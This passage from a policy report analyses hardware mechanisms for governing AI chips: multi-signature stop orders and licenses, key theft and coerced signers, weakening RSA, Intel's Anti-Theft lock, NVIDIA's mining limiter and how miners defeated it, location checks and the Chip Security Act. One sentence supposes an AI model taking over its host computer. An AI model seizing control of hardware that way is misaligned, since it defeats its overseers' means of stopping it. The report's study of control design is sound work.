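The enclosure protects all this from physical attack. Its walls can contain a mesh of fine conductors, with sensors that measure its electrical properties. If someone cuts through the mesh, the device erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by setting thousands of antifuses. The 2025 design keeps this response separate from the guarantee processor so that no outside message can trigger it. A forged order could therefore halt a chip but not destroy it. Someone with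 physical access could still destroy it, and in the 2024 version the chip also disables itself if the main power and the backup battery both fail.

Much depends on the enclosure because it holds the list of approved signers, and an attacker who could rewrite that list would not need to forge anything. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could break into the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, though at an unknown cost per device. They counted only four products with the top US government rating for physical protection, all small security modules. Accelerators give off far more heat than these modules, and O'Gara and colleagues list cooling them without weakening the enclosure as an open research problem.

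### How a chip counts signatures

Five governments could share authority over a chip, with any three able to approve an order. Petrie and Aarne give sample code for approving firmware updates this way, and the same steps would work for a stop order or a license.

1. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the message.
2. It looks up each signer on its list and ignores signatures from anyone else.
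3. It ignores a second signature from the same signer.
4. It uses the signer's public key to check that the signature matches the hash.
5. When it has counted three valid signatures, it accepts the message.

Without the third step, a thief with one key could sign three times. The fourth step prevents an attacker from combining signatures from different orders, because all three must match the same hash.

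A threshold signature is a more compact method. Each government holds a share of one private key, and any three can produce a signature together without assembling the whole key. The chip needs only one public key and makes one check. This would suit Petrie's tiny security blocks, which have little room for a list of signers. But you normally can't tell from the signature which governments approved the order, so it would be harder to hold them to account.

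Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder but also makes genuine orders more likely to fail. Suppose each of the five keys has a 5 percent chance of being stolen, independently of the others. The chance that a thief obtains at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent.

Suppose also that each signer has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when the authority needs a signature. The table shows both risks, calculated here from illustrative percentages.

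| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can forge an order | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only key there is | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five keys makes forgery by theft and the failure of a genuine order each about forty times less likely than with a single key. Requiring all five makes the risk of forgery by theft negligible, but nearly a quarter of genuine orders would fail.

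These figures depend heavily on the keys being independent. If all five governments bought the same model of key-storage device, and that model had a 1 percent chance of a flaw that exposed every key stored in it, the risk of forgery under the three-of-five rule would rise from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Using different equipment, staff and buildings would therefore improve security more than adding a sixth or seventh signer with the same arrangements as the others.

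### A veto can keep chips running or halt them

A stop order that lacks a required signature is invalid, so the chip keeps running. A license that lacks one is also invalid, but the chip then halts when its allowance runs out. Under the same voting rule, signers who withhold a required signature can therefore prevent a halt in a stop-order system and cause one in a license system.

| Signatures required | Who can halt a chip with a stop order | Who can halt a chip by refusing a license |
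|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | Any one signer | All five together |
| Any 3 of 5 | Any three signers | Any three signers |
| All 5 | All five together | Any one signer |

Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or a majority of governments could reduce any single party's control over an off-switch. This is true if the governments are approving an order to stop the chips. But if the chips need a license to keep running, and every government must sign it, any one government can stop them by refusing to sign.

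Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose the reverse for licenses. A signature from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so the chip would stop only if they all agreed to withhold their signatures. This protects owners well against a hostile government. But it is also the rule most vulnerable to key theft, with a 23 percent chance of forgery in the example above, and a state that wanted to protect its own companies could keep licensing them even if the others objected.

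Accidental absences matter less for licenses than the 23 percent failure rate suggests, because a failed request can be repeated. If a chip has seven days of licensed work left and its owner requests a new license every day, all seven requests would have to fail before it halted. With all five signatures required, the chance of that is about one in 33,000, assuming that absences on different days are unrelated (calculated here). Retrying doesn't help with an emergency stop order, which can't wait a day, and it helps little against deliberate refusals, since a government that refuses today will probably refuse all week.

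Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could secretly find a way around the controls on its own chips, then refuse to sign the next update, causing everyone else's chips to lock when the current one expired. They propose requiring every signature for a new set of rules but only some, such as a majority, to extend the old set. A deadlock would then leave the existing rules in force.

### Contradictory orders with genuine signatures

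The remedy makes cheating possible. All the signers might approve stricter rules, and then a few of them might secretly sign an extension of the old rules for their own data centers. Chips that receive only the extension cannot detect that new rules exist. The cheaters would not need to forge or alter anything, because their signatures on the extension are genuine.

The same trick could work on a stop order. Suppose any two of five governments can approve an order. Two sign an order numbered 42 that halts a chip, and another two sign a different order, also numbered 42, that leaves it at full speed. The chip accepts whichever arrives first and rejects the other as a repeat, so the owner, who controls the network connection, can choose between them. If orders need three signatures, any two contradictory orders must share at least one of the five signers. A rule that nobody may sign both would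 prevent the conflict.

To enforce that rule, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting messages. They leave the details to further research. They also suggest having chips report their firmware version, but a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and couldn't report.

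These gaps largely support Ansari's conclusion that shared control over disabling chips has been "proposed conceptually but not designed in detail." Ansari rates a related idea, requiring several parties to approve a training run, as speculative because no prototype exists. Unanswered questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers, how much delay the approvals would add, and what to do when a signer doesn't respond. Aarne and Petrie's extensions partly answer the last question for firmware updates, and the sample code shows that counting signatures is simple. There is still no full procedure for deciding on an order, signing it, and replacing a signer who disappears.

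### Stolen keys

In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA, the leading accelerator company, and leaked two of its code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals used them to sign malware. The certificates covered Windows software rather than the firmware on NVIDIA's chips, so the thieves could not have used them to control a GPU. But a chip without a reliable clock could also accept an order signed with an expired key, because it couldn't check the expiry date.

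Petrie recommends giving different batches of chips different keys. If a million chips came in 20 equal batches, stealing one key would expose 50,000 of them. This helps only if the keys are stored in different places, since a thief who got into a vault containing all 20 could take them all.

A thief with enough FlexHEG keys could take over the signing authority as well as issue false licenses. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change the list of signers, so under a three-of-five rule a thief with three keys could replace all five governments' keys with new ones. The governments could then no longer sign anything the chip would accept. Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring more signatures for more important changes. That rule would suit changes to the list of signers, which could require all five signatures because a delay of a few days would do little harm.

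After a theft, the authority has to make chips stop accepting the stolen keys. It could send a signed message canceling them, but the holder of a smuggled chip running on forged licenses would block it, just as they would block a stop order. So the cancellation has to happen by default. FlexHEG could manage this if one set of keys signed licenses and another signed firmware updates. A thief with the license keys could keep a chip running only until its firmware expired, at most three months later in the example above, and the next update would remove those keys. The update keys could stay offline, because the signers would need them only a few times a year.

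Petrie and colleagues listed stolen and deleted keys among their open questions in 2024. Splitting the keys by purpose would limit the damage from theft but would also give the authority a second set of keys that it could lose. If the signers lost too many update keys, every chip would lock within three months.

### A coerced or abusive authority

A government can also misuse a key it holds legitimately. A court, a spy agency or a new president might order officials to halt a rival's chips, and the message would pass every cryptographic check. Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers can resist the same pressure. If three of five signers were in one country, its government could obtain all the signatures it needed. Three allied governments might also act together, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a large majority could agree on a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by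 one state. They expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason.

Petrie and colleagues argue that the system would add little to what governments can already do, since a state could allow chip sales only to licensed cloud companies and tell those companies what to allow. This is a fair point about domestic companies, but it is less convincing across borders, because a government usually cannot give orders to a foreign data center, whereas a license requirement could let it shut one down.

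General rules are harder to abuse than individual licenses. A rule that limits every training run to the same size also affects the government that signs it, but an official can refuse a license to one company and give no reason. To reduce the harm from such refusals, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a baseline set of tasks that a chip can always perform, even without a license. These might include any work on a small group of chips, or running certain AI models that the authority has permanently approved. A hospital using one of those models could keep running it during a political dispute.

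The baseline is only useful if it is permanent, because an abusive authority would otherwise remove it first. But then nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model within the baseline, chip owners could keep using that method indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne add that a generous baseline would leave the authority little to control, and that a very small one would hardly differ from none.

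A government can also find it hard to prove that its officials have behaved properly. Anyone can show that a license exists by producing it, but to prove that nobody licensed a particular missing chip, the government would need trustworthy records from every device that held a copy of its key. A rival might want this proof because a government could report chips as lost and then secretly license them for a hidden data center.

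### When signature algorithms grow weak

A forger who can work out a private key from the public one doesn't need to steal the key or pressure its owner. In RSA, one of the oldest signature systems, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can find the two primes can sign messages as the owner. There would be no break-in for the owner to notice, and requiring five signatures would help little if all five keys had the same weakness.

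In September 2026, AI helped researchers factor larger RSA numbers than anyone had publicly factored. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19 with Claude. The AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs and used otherwise idle machines.

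Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of data-center GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys. The standard formula for the best known factoring method supports this, implying that a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one (calculated here), an amount of work well within reach of a large AI company. In early November, Google DeepMind announced two further weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found within weeks. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026) reports that one gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk.

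The chip designs discussed so far do not rely on such keys. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which depend on a different mathematical problem. Forzani's design uses a shared secret key, and Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that quantum computers can't break. But the 163-bit elliptic-curve keys behind Petrie's estimate of circuit size are only about as strong as 1024-bit RSA. The factoring records do not apply to elliptic curves, but they are another reason to accept the larger circuit that longer keys need.

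The 829-bit record stood for more than six years, and then the record was broken twice in 16 days, so a long period without progress is poor evidence that a key will stay safe. A chip designed in 2027 might still be running in 2037, and its signature method has to stay secure that long. Nobody can replace Petrie's hard-wired public keys, and Ansari notes that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware has to be replaced too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns more generally that flaws in AI chips' security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

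FlexHEG's processor can receive new keys and algorithms in an update, but the signers have to issue it before anyone can forge the old signatures. After that, a forger can sign updates too, and the chip can't distinguish them from genuine ones.

If a key is fixed in silicon, the designer has to build in its replacement from the start. The designer could wire in a second public key that uses a different algorithm, and the authority could then send a message retiring the first key if it becomes unsafe. Under stop orders, an honest owner would want that message because it protects against sabotage, but under licenses, the holder of a smuggled chip would block it and keep using forged licenses.

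Licenses would be safer if each carried two signatures from the beginning, one for each key. A forger would have to break both algorithms, and no one would need to notify the chip when the first one failed. Petrie's advice to mix algorithms across the security blocks has much the same effect. Using two signatures requires more circuitry and increases the risk of accidental shutdown, since losing either private key would eventually halt every chip.

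## Two products that shipped: Intel's Anti-Theft laptops and Nvidia's mining limiter

Nobody has yet tried FlexHEG or Petrie's licenses on customers, but two older commercial products used similar ideas. From 2008, laptops with Intel's Anti-Theft Technology could lock themselves after a theft, either on a remote order or because they had lost contact with a server. In 2021 NVIDIA sold graphics cards that slowed themselves down, without an outside order, when they detected cryptocurrency mining. NVIDIA therefore didn't have to get a message to a stolen machine, as Intel did, but it had to recognize mining and protect the detection software.

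### A remote order backed by a timer

Lenovo announced some of the first laptops with Intel's Anti-Theft feature in December 2008, according to Dark Reading's *Lenovo To Ship Notebooks With Support for Intel Anti-Theft PC Protection*. Intel described how to lock a laptop remotely in a white paper on its 2010 processors. When someone reported a laptop missing, an administrator flagged it in a central database. The next time the laptop went online, it contacted the server, received an order that Intel called a "poison pill", and locked. A locked laptop would not start its operating system, even if the thief replaced the hard drive, and could also block access to the keys that decrypted the owner's data.

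The lock ran on the management engine, a small separate computer inside Intel's chipset. According to *INTEL ME*, a talk by Skochinsky and Corna based on public documents and reverse engineering, the engine accepted a poison pill, the order to lock a laptop, only if Intel had signed it. Customers decided which laptops to lock but could not make a valid order without Intel.

In Tom's Hardware's *Intel vPro In 2012, Small Business Advantage, And Anti-Theft Tech*, a reviewer used Norton's version of the service to lock a connected test computer in about 45 seconds. The reviewer added that a clever thief could keep the order from ever arriving by staying off the network.

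The timer dealt with that thief by locking any laptop that had not checked in for a set period, without needing a message from anyone. Intel's example was a financial officer's laptop that had to check in every day. The default in the consumer service was 21 days, according to McAfee's *Set the auto-lock timer*, and the owner could change it.

A long timer gave a thief more time with the data. Intel's *Notebook Computer Study Reveals Security Implications of Mobile Workforce* (2009) put the average cost of a lost laptop at $8,950 if the company noticed the same day, and at up to $115,849 if it took more than a week. Intel paid for the study, which covered only 138 lost laptops and measured how soon companies noticed a loss, not how soon they locked the machine. Still, it gives a reason to prefer a daily timer for sensitive data, even though an owner might be locked out after a weekend without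 internet access.

Intel combined a stop order with something close to a license. If someone blocked the order, the laptop still locked when its timer ran out. The same combination would suit data-center chips. An authority could halt connected chips within seconds by sending a stop order. An owner who cut the connection to avoid the order would gain at most about 8.2 days on an A100 under Petrie's example license, provided that the chip held no spare licenses.

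### Sending the order by text message

Intel also tried to make the order harder to avoid. The earlier routes (wired networks, Wi-Fi and virtual private networks) all required the stolen laptop to connect to the internet first (Threatpost, 2010). In March 2011 Intel introduced a version that could receive the poison pill as an encrypted, authenticated text message over a 3G network, according to Dark Reading's *New Core vPro processors offer the increased performance of Intel’s new microarchitecture*. The 3G modem had to connect directly to the chipset, so the order did not depend on the laptop's operating system.

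The new version also sent back a confirmation. Intel engineer Matt Primrose told IT World Canada that administrators would no longer have to wonder whether the lock had worked. If no confirmation arrived, however, they still would not have known.

A phone modem would do little against someone with smuggled accelerators. Data centers are full of metal and often have poor reception, and the holder could remove the antenna or shield the room. A modem is more promising against an AI model that has taken over the host computer, because the data center's owner would be willing to maintain a separate radio link.

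### Owners locked out of their own machines

An owner who recovered a laptop could unlock it with a password. McAfee's *Unlock your device* also describes what to do if the owner had forgotten the password. The locked laptop displayed a 26-character ID, which the owner typed into the service's website on another computer. The website returned a temporary code to type into the laptop. The laptop didn't need a network connection, because the owner copied the ID and code by hand. Petrie proposes much the same procedure for licensing disconnected accelerators.

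The timer could also lock a machine that nobody had stolen. WinMagic, an encryption company that supported Intel's feature, describes one case in *Intel AT was enabled; Device has since been re-imaged*. A customer reinstalled a computer's software without first switching off Anti-Theft. The new installation didn't include the program that checked in with the server, but the timer kept running, so the computer locked every ten minutes. WinMagic called this "surprisingly common".

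The timer couldn't distinguish this customer from a thief who had wiped the disk, and it had to keep working after a wipe to be a good defense against theft. Data center operators reinstall software on many servers at once, so a similar mistake with licenses could halt a whole cluster. However, their staff are more likely than a laptop owner to test a change on a few machines first.

### How Intel ended the service

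Intel began to withdraw the service in September 2013. Its *Product Change Notification* ended sales of the cards that customers bought to activate the service, because demand had "shifted to other Intel products." Intel gave that reason only for the cards, not for closing the whole service, though weak demand could plausibly explain both. Customers had to pay for a subscription and set up the protection before a theft, and some laptop makers never enabled the feature, as Tom's Hardware noted in 2012.

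Intel dropped the feature from its management engine firmware in version 10.0, in 2014. Intel says version 1.x of its service ended on March 31, 2015, and support ended on December 31, 2015. WinMagic's *Support for Intel AntiTheft (Intel AT) will be deprecated* puts the end of support earlier, in April 2014, perhaps because Intel gave its partners a different schedule. Intel's dates are the better guide to when its customers lost the service.

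Some machines stayed enrolled after that. In February 2020 the owner of a Dell office computer asked for help on the company's forum because the Anti-Theft screen was showing the message "Platform Attack Detected". The thread, *Help* (2020), includes a copy of McAfee's support document. McAfee had ended technical support in March 2015, and its staff had no access to customers' unlock passwords. Users of version 1.5 could no longer reach the website. Intel's support page, last reviewed in September 2023, still referred locked-out owners to McAfee or the computer's manufacturer. A rightful owner who had forgotten the password might therefore have found nobody able to issue an unlock code.

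A licensing authority for accelerators could leave its customers in the same position if it lost its funding or legal mandate. Every chip would then halt when its allowance ran out, even if its owner had followed all the rules. The authority could issue a permanent release before it closed, but holders of smuggled chips would want it too, and a thief who could forge it would never need another license. A release valid only for listed chips whose owners were in good standing would be safer. The authority would have to prepare it well in advance, while it still had staff and a working key.

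Intel's experience is good evidence that an order needs a timer as a backup, because laptops and accelerators can both go offline. It is much weaker evidence that a lock would survive a determined attack. The laptop's owner wanted the lock and held the password, but an accelerator's owner may be the person the authority wants to stop, so only the authority could be allowed to unlock the chip. Most laptop thieves also have only one machine to sell, while someone with 10,000 smuggled accelerators could pay a laboratory to study the lock.

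### NVIDIA's throttle without an outside order

People can earn money by using graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency, which means repeating a calculation called a hash as fast as possible. In early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers couldn't find any. In response, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that it would limit mining on the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on February 25. The card's driver, the software that lets a computer use it, checked for features of the algorithm behind Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency. If it found them, the card mined at about half speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060*.

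Detection, trigger and throttle were all inside the customer's computer, so no order crossed a network where an attacker could intercept or block it. But the driver did the detecting, and it ran on a computer the miner controlled. To keep miners from editing the driver, NVIDIA relied on what it called a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The card used digital signatures to check that its driver and firmware came from NVIDIA.

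PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that NVIDIA first said nobody could hack the software to remove the limit, then revised its statement to say that "end users" could not remove it. The revised claim did not cover NVIDIA's own staff.

### A genuine driver with missing code

Less than three weeks after the launch, NVIDIA itself accidentally removed the limit. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the company released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and Windows testers without all of the throttling code. The cards accepted the driver because it had NVIDIA's genuine signature. NVIDIA withdrew it and told TechRadar that it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). By then people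 had copies to share, and the driver had no expiry date. Before this release, miners could not avoid the limit by installing an older driver, because every earlier driver for the card enforced it.

A single driver release permanently undid the throttle for many owners of an RTX 3060. But the driver was for Windows, and the largest miners preferred Linux. Some of NVIDIA's other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the card's data connection to the rest of the computer.

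This was a faulty release with a valid signature, which is the most serious risk for firmware licensing. It didn't require a stolen key, unlike the misuse of NVIDIA's certificates in 2022. A minimum version number would not have helped, because 470.05 was newer than the drivers that enforced the limit and miners had no reason to install a later one. An expiry date would have worked better. If drivers had expired after three months, as FlexHEG's updates might, miners would have been unable to use 470.05 by the summer.

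The card's default made the mistake worse, because the card ran at full speed when the throttling code was missing. If NVIDIA had designed it to run at half speed until a complete driver confirmed that the work was not mining, the faulty driver would have slowed down games, and NVIDIA's testers would probably have noticed before the release. Accelerators that slow down without a valid license would have the same advantage, because a mistake in the licensing software would usually lead a lawful customer to complain, although that customer's chips would have to slow down first.

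### How miners got past the limit

In May 2021 NVIDIA extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. New RTX 3060 cards received an improved version, according to TechRadar's *The light hash rate Nvidia RTX 3080 is real*. HEXUS described the original limit as "easily swerved". The new cards carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", so buyers could tell they were limited. Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* reports that cards customers already owned kept their full speed, so miners could still use or resell them.

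The improved limit lasted about a year. Mining programs first recovered part of the lost speed, and then in May 2022 NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining power, announced software that restored full speed on most Lite Hash Rate cards. That September Ethereum switched to a system without mining, so the limiter had nothing left to detect.

Miners had a strong incentive to get past the limit. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit. If halving the speed halved the profit, the limit cost a miner with 1,000 cards about $2,500 a day (calculated here). The real loss was probably larger, because a card at half speed may still use more than half the electricity. Once one programmer had found a workaround, every other miner could download it.

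The incentive to defeat a throttle would be far greater for accelerators. If each rented for $2 an hour, 10,000 of them would bring in $480,000 a day at full speed and $96,000 at one-fifth speed. Whoever defeated the throttle would gain $384,000 a day, enough to pay for a large team of engineers.

Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to detect, because every miner ran the same public algorithm and ordinary games did nothing like it. AI work is much more varied, and forbidden and permitted jobs use mostly the same arithmetic. Large AI companies also write much of their own software and could change how a job looks to a detector. Since miners could disguise a calculation that everyone knew in advance, a throttle that depends on recognizing a type of AI work will probably be easier to fool, whether the detector is in the driver or on the chip. Petrie's licenses avoid this problem by counting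 all of a chip's work.

The small number of owners makes inspection easier for the authority. NVIDIA couldn't inspect the homes and warehouses of everyone who bought a graphics card, and miners had little to fear from being caught. Inspectors could visit the data centers that hold most of the world's accelerators, though inspections would deter cloud companies more than smugglers or hostile states.

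A state that bypassed a throttle on its accelerators could also keep the bypass secret more easily. Two technology websites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, revealed the faulty driver, and NiceHash advertised its software to attract customers. A state would have good reason to tell nobody, so an authority could not take a lack of reported bypasses as evidence that its throttle still worked.

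## Chip location checks in Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA's mining limiter never contacted anyone outside the customer's computer. The company's Fleet Intelligence software now reports the locations of some of the AI chips it has sold, but this link only sends information out from the chips. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to be able to check that their chips have not been smuggled. A location check can give an authority a reason to throttle a chip, but it includes no way to trigger the throttling or carry it out.

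### How a delay limits the distance

GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The method with the most support relies on the speed of light instead. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge containing a nonce. The chip signs a reply with its attestation key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

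Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the challenge went out, the signal can have spent at most 1 millisecond traveling each way, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur would then have to wait at least 25 milliseconds for an answer. (The calculations in this part are this report's own.)

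The real distance is usually well below the limit, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 1 millisecond, it would add 100 kilometers to the limit. The server could subtract an allowance for this, but a chip that signed faster than expected would then look nearer than it was. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light through fiber, so a cautious authority facing an opponent who could build a radio link would treat a 2-millisecond round trip as a limit of 300 kilometers.

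Near a border, the circle can extend into another country. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not prove that a chip was still in Vietnam. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles, or 80 kilometers. With a single landmark, that accuracy would require a round trip of no more than 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark would have to be close to the data center.

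Estimates of the cost of location checks differ, but all are small. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts the cost of setting up a software-only system and running it for several years at less than $1 million. Transformer cites another estimate from the same institute of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The estimate of under $1 million may assume that the system can use existing servers, as a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 did. Spread over 100,000 chips, even $12.5 million a year would be $125 per chip.

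### Late replies and missing ones

An adversary who delays a reply makes the chip look farther away. Ten extra milliseconds would add 1,000 kilometers to the distance limit, and the circle might then include countries where the chip is not allowed. Relaying the challenge to a distant chip doesn't help either, because the round trip adds delay, and the nonce prevents the adversary from replaying an old reply.

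To make a chip seem nearer to the server than it is, an adversary would need to send a valid signature from somewhere closer. Someone who had extracted the chip's attestation key could do this while the chip was in another country. The speed of light limits the distance to whatever holds the key, so the check is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key.

Blocking is far easier. If someone unplugs a cable, the server receives nothing, just as it would if the chip were broken, switched off or in storage. Suppose 500 of 100,000 chips are silent on any given day for innocent reasons, and a smuggler then removes 50. Officials would see 550 silent chips, of which only one in 11 was stolen. The stolen chips would stand out more over time, especially if all 50 disappeared from the same building and never came back, but by then they could be in another country.

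People therefore have to follow up on suspicious results. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an owner could stage it or generate it with AI. Delay checks also reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage.

Meanwhile the silent chip keeps running, as it does when someone blocks a stop order.

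### What Fleet Intelligence does

In December 2025 TRT World reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated an optional feature that estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The software became generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source agent on their servers, and the agent sends readings from the chips to NVIDIA's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the agent works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but supports cryptographic attestation only on the last two.

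That leaves out the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. Without attestation, NVIDIA relies on reports from software on the owner's server, and an owner who altered that software might be able to misreport which chips were there. The omission is odd, since the H100 has an attestation key and researchers have already used it to demonstrate delay checks.

Participation was voluntary at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software unlikely to do much against smuggling. But in November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to NVIDIA's chips. Under the stricter requirement of November 30, some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI will have to use the tool to show the US Commerce Department which chips they have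 and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia has not announced a start date, explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits, or disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its strongest sanction is probably to stop selling to a customer who refuses. That could work well on a growing cloud company, which will want the next generation of chips, but not on a front company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

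The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Few of those are likely among the 100,000 or more GPUs enrolled in the tool. The tool is more useful for showing that a cloud company still has the chips it bought, which makes it harder for the company to resell them secretly.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that if a chip did report from China, NVIDIA could at most use the data to work out how it got there. Because the agent is read-only, someone eavesdropping on the reporting channel might learn where chips are, and someone forging reports could create a false record or set off an investigation, but neither could use the channel to halt a hospital's computer.

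### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in the House on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

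On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose agreement the bill needed, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. People familiar with the talks said that the bill had changed little and that the full defense package could appear within days. Congress still has to pass the package.

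The latest full text published before Scott's approval is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June 28 proposal to add the Act to the House's defense bill. This version of the Act would give the Commerce Department one year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check whether somebody has diverted them. Delay checks with a landmark server would qualify, as would periodic on-site audits or regular declarations by a trusted company that it still has all its chips. Audits and declarations need no connection to the chip, so data centers that stay off the internet could comply.

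The department could therefore carry out the law without creating any new channel to a chip. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States. Breaking its rules would be an export violation, so the penalties would fall on people and companies while the chips kept running.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits might give an owner time to move evidence before inspectors arrive. The criticism is fair, since the bill's wording doesn't require surprise visits. Rehman also complains about the deadlines. The 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms, half the time the current version would allow. Stronger ones might not become mandatory until about four years after the law passed.

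A smaller change may matter more for blocked messages. The March text that Rehman quotes required the department's final rule to make companies report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may include" such a requirement but doesn't have to. If the department left it out, a company whose chips stopped responding might not have to tell anyone until it had better evidence of smuggling.

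### Does the Act rule out a kill switch?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quoting an earlier version, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text is weaker, stating only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing would use a location check to slow or stop a chip outside a permitted area. This wording means the Act can't be read as an order to install kill switches, but it doesn't forbid the department from requiring them.

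Another part of the June text lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms after a study, which must examine ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips, including how they affect performance. A future official might argue that this permits a throttle. The department's lawyers would probably advise against it, because Congress specifically said the Act did not call for kill switches, but the wording doesn't settle whether a throttle is allowed.

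Earlier drafts came closer to endorsing a throttle. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says they would have required the department to study mechanisms that degrade a chip's performance or switch it off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* likewise says the 2025 draft postponed performance throttling until after a feasibility study. The June text no longer names either kind of mechanism as a subject for study. Unless negotiators rewrote these clauses in December, the Act will help officials find chips but leave throttling or disabling them to other laws, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

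### The objections

NVIDIA's published objections are to kill switches, not location checks. In August 2025 Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Reber did not object to software that customers control, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

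Supporters of the Act use that exception against him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that delay checks need only a software update, cannot read a customer's data and cannot affect a chip's operation, even if the chip has moved. This is a good answer to the charge that the Act would create a kill switch. The Clipper comparison fits some throttle designs much better than it fits delay checks, particularly designs in which an authority keeps a copy of every chip's secret key.

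But the Fund also reassures buyers that the chip's owner would control the software, which means the owner could turn it off. This isn't a problem when a company wants to prove its honesty, but a smuggler could use it to avoid detection unless someone investigates chips that don't report. Giving owners more control therefore makes the system more dependent on inspectors.

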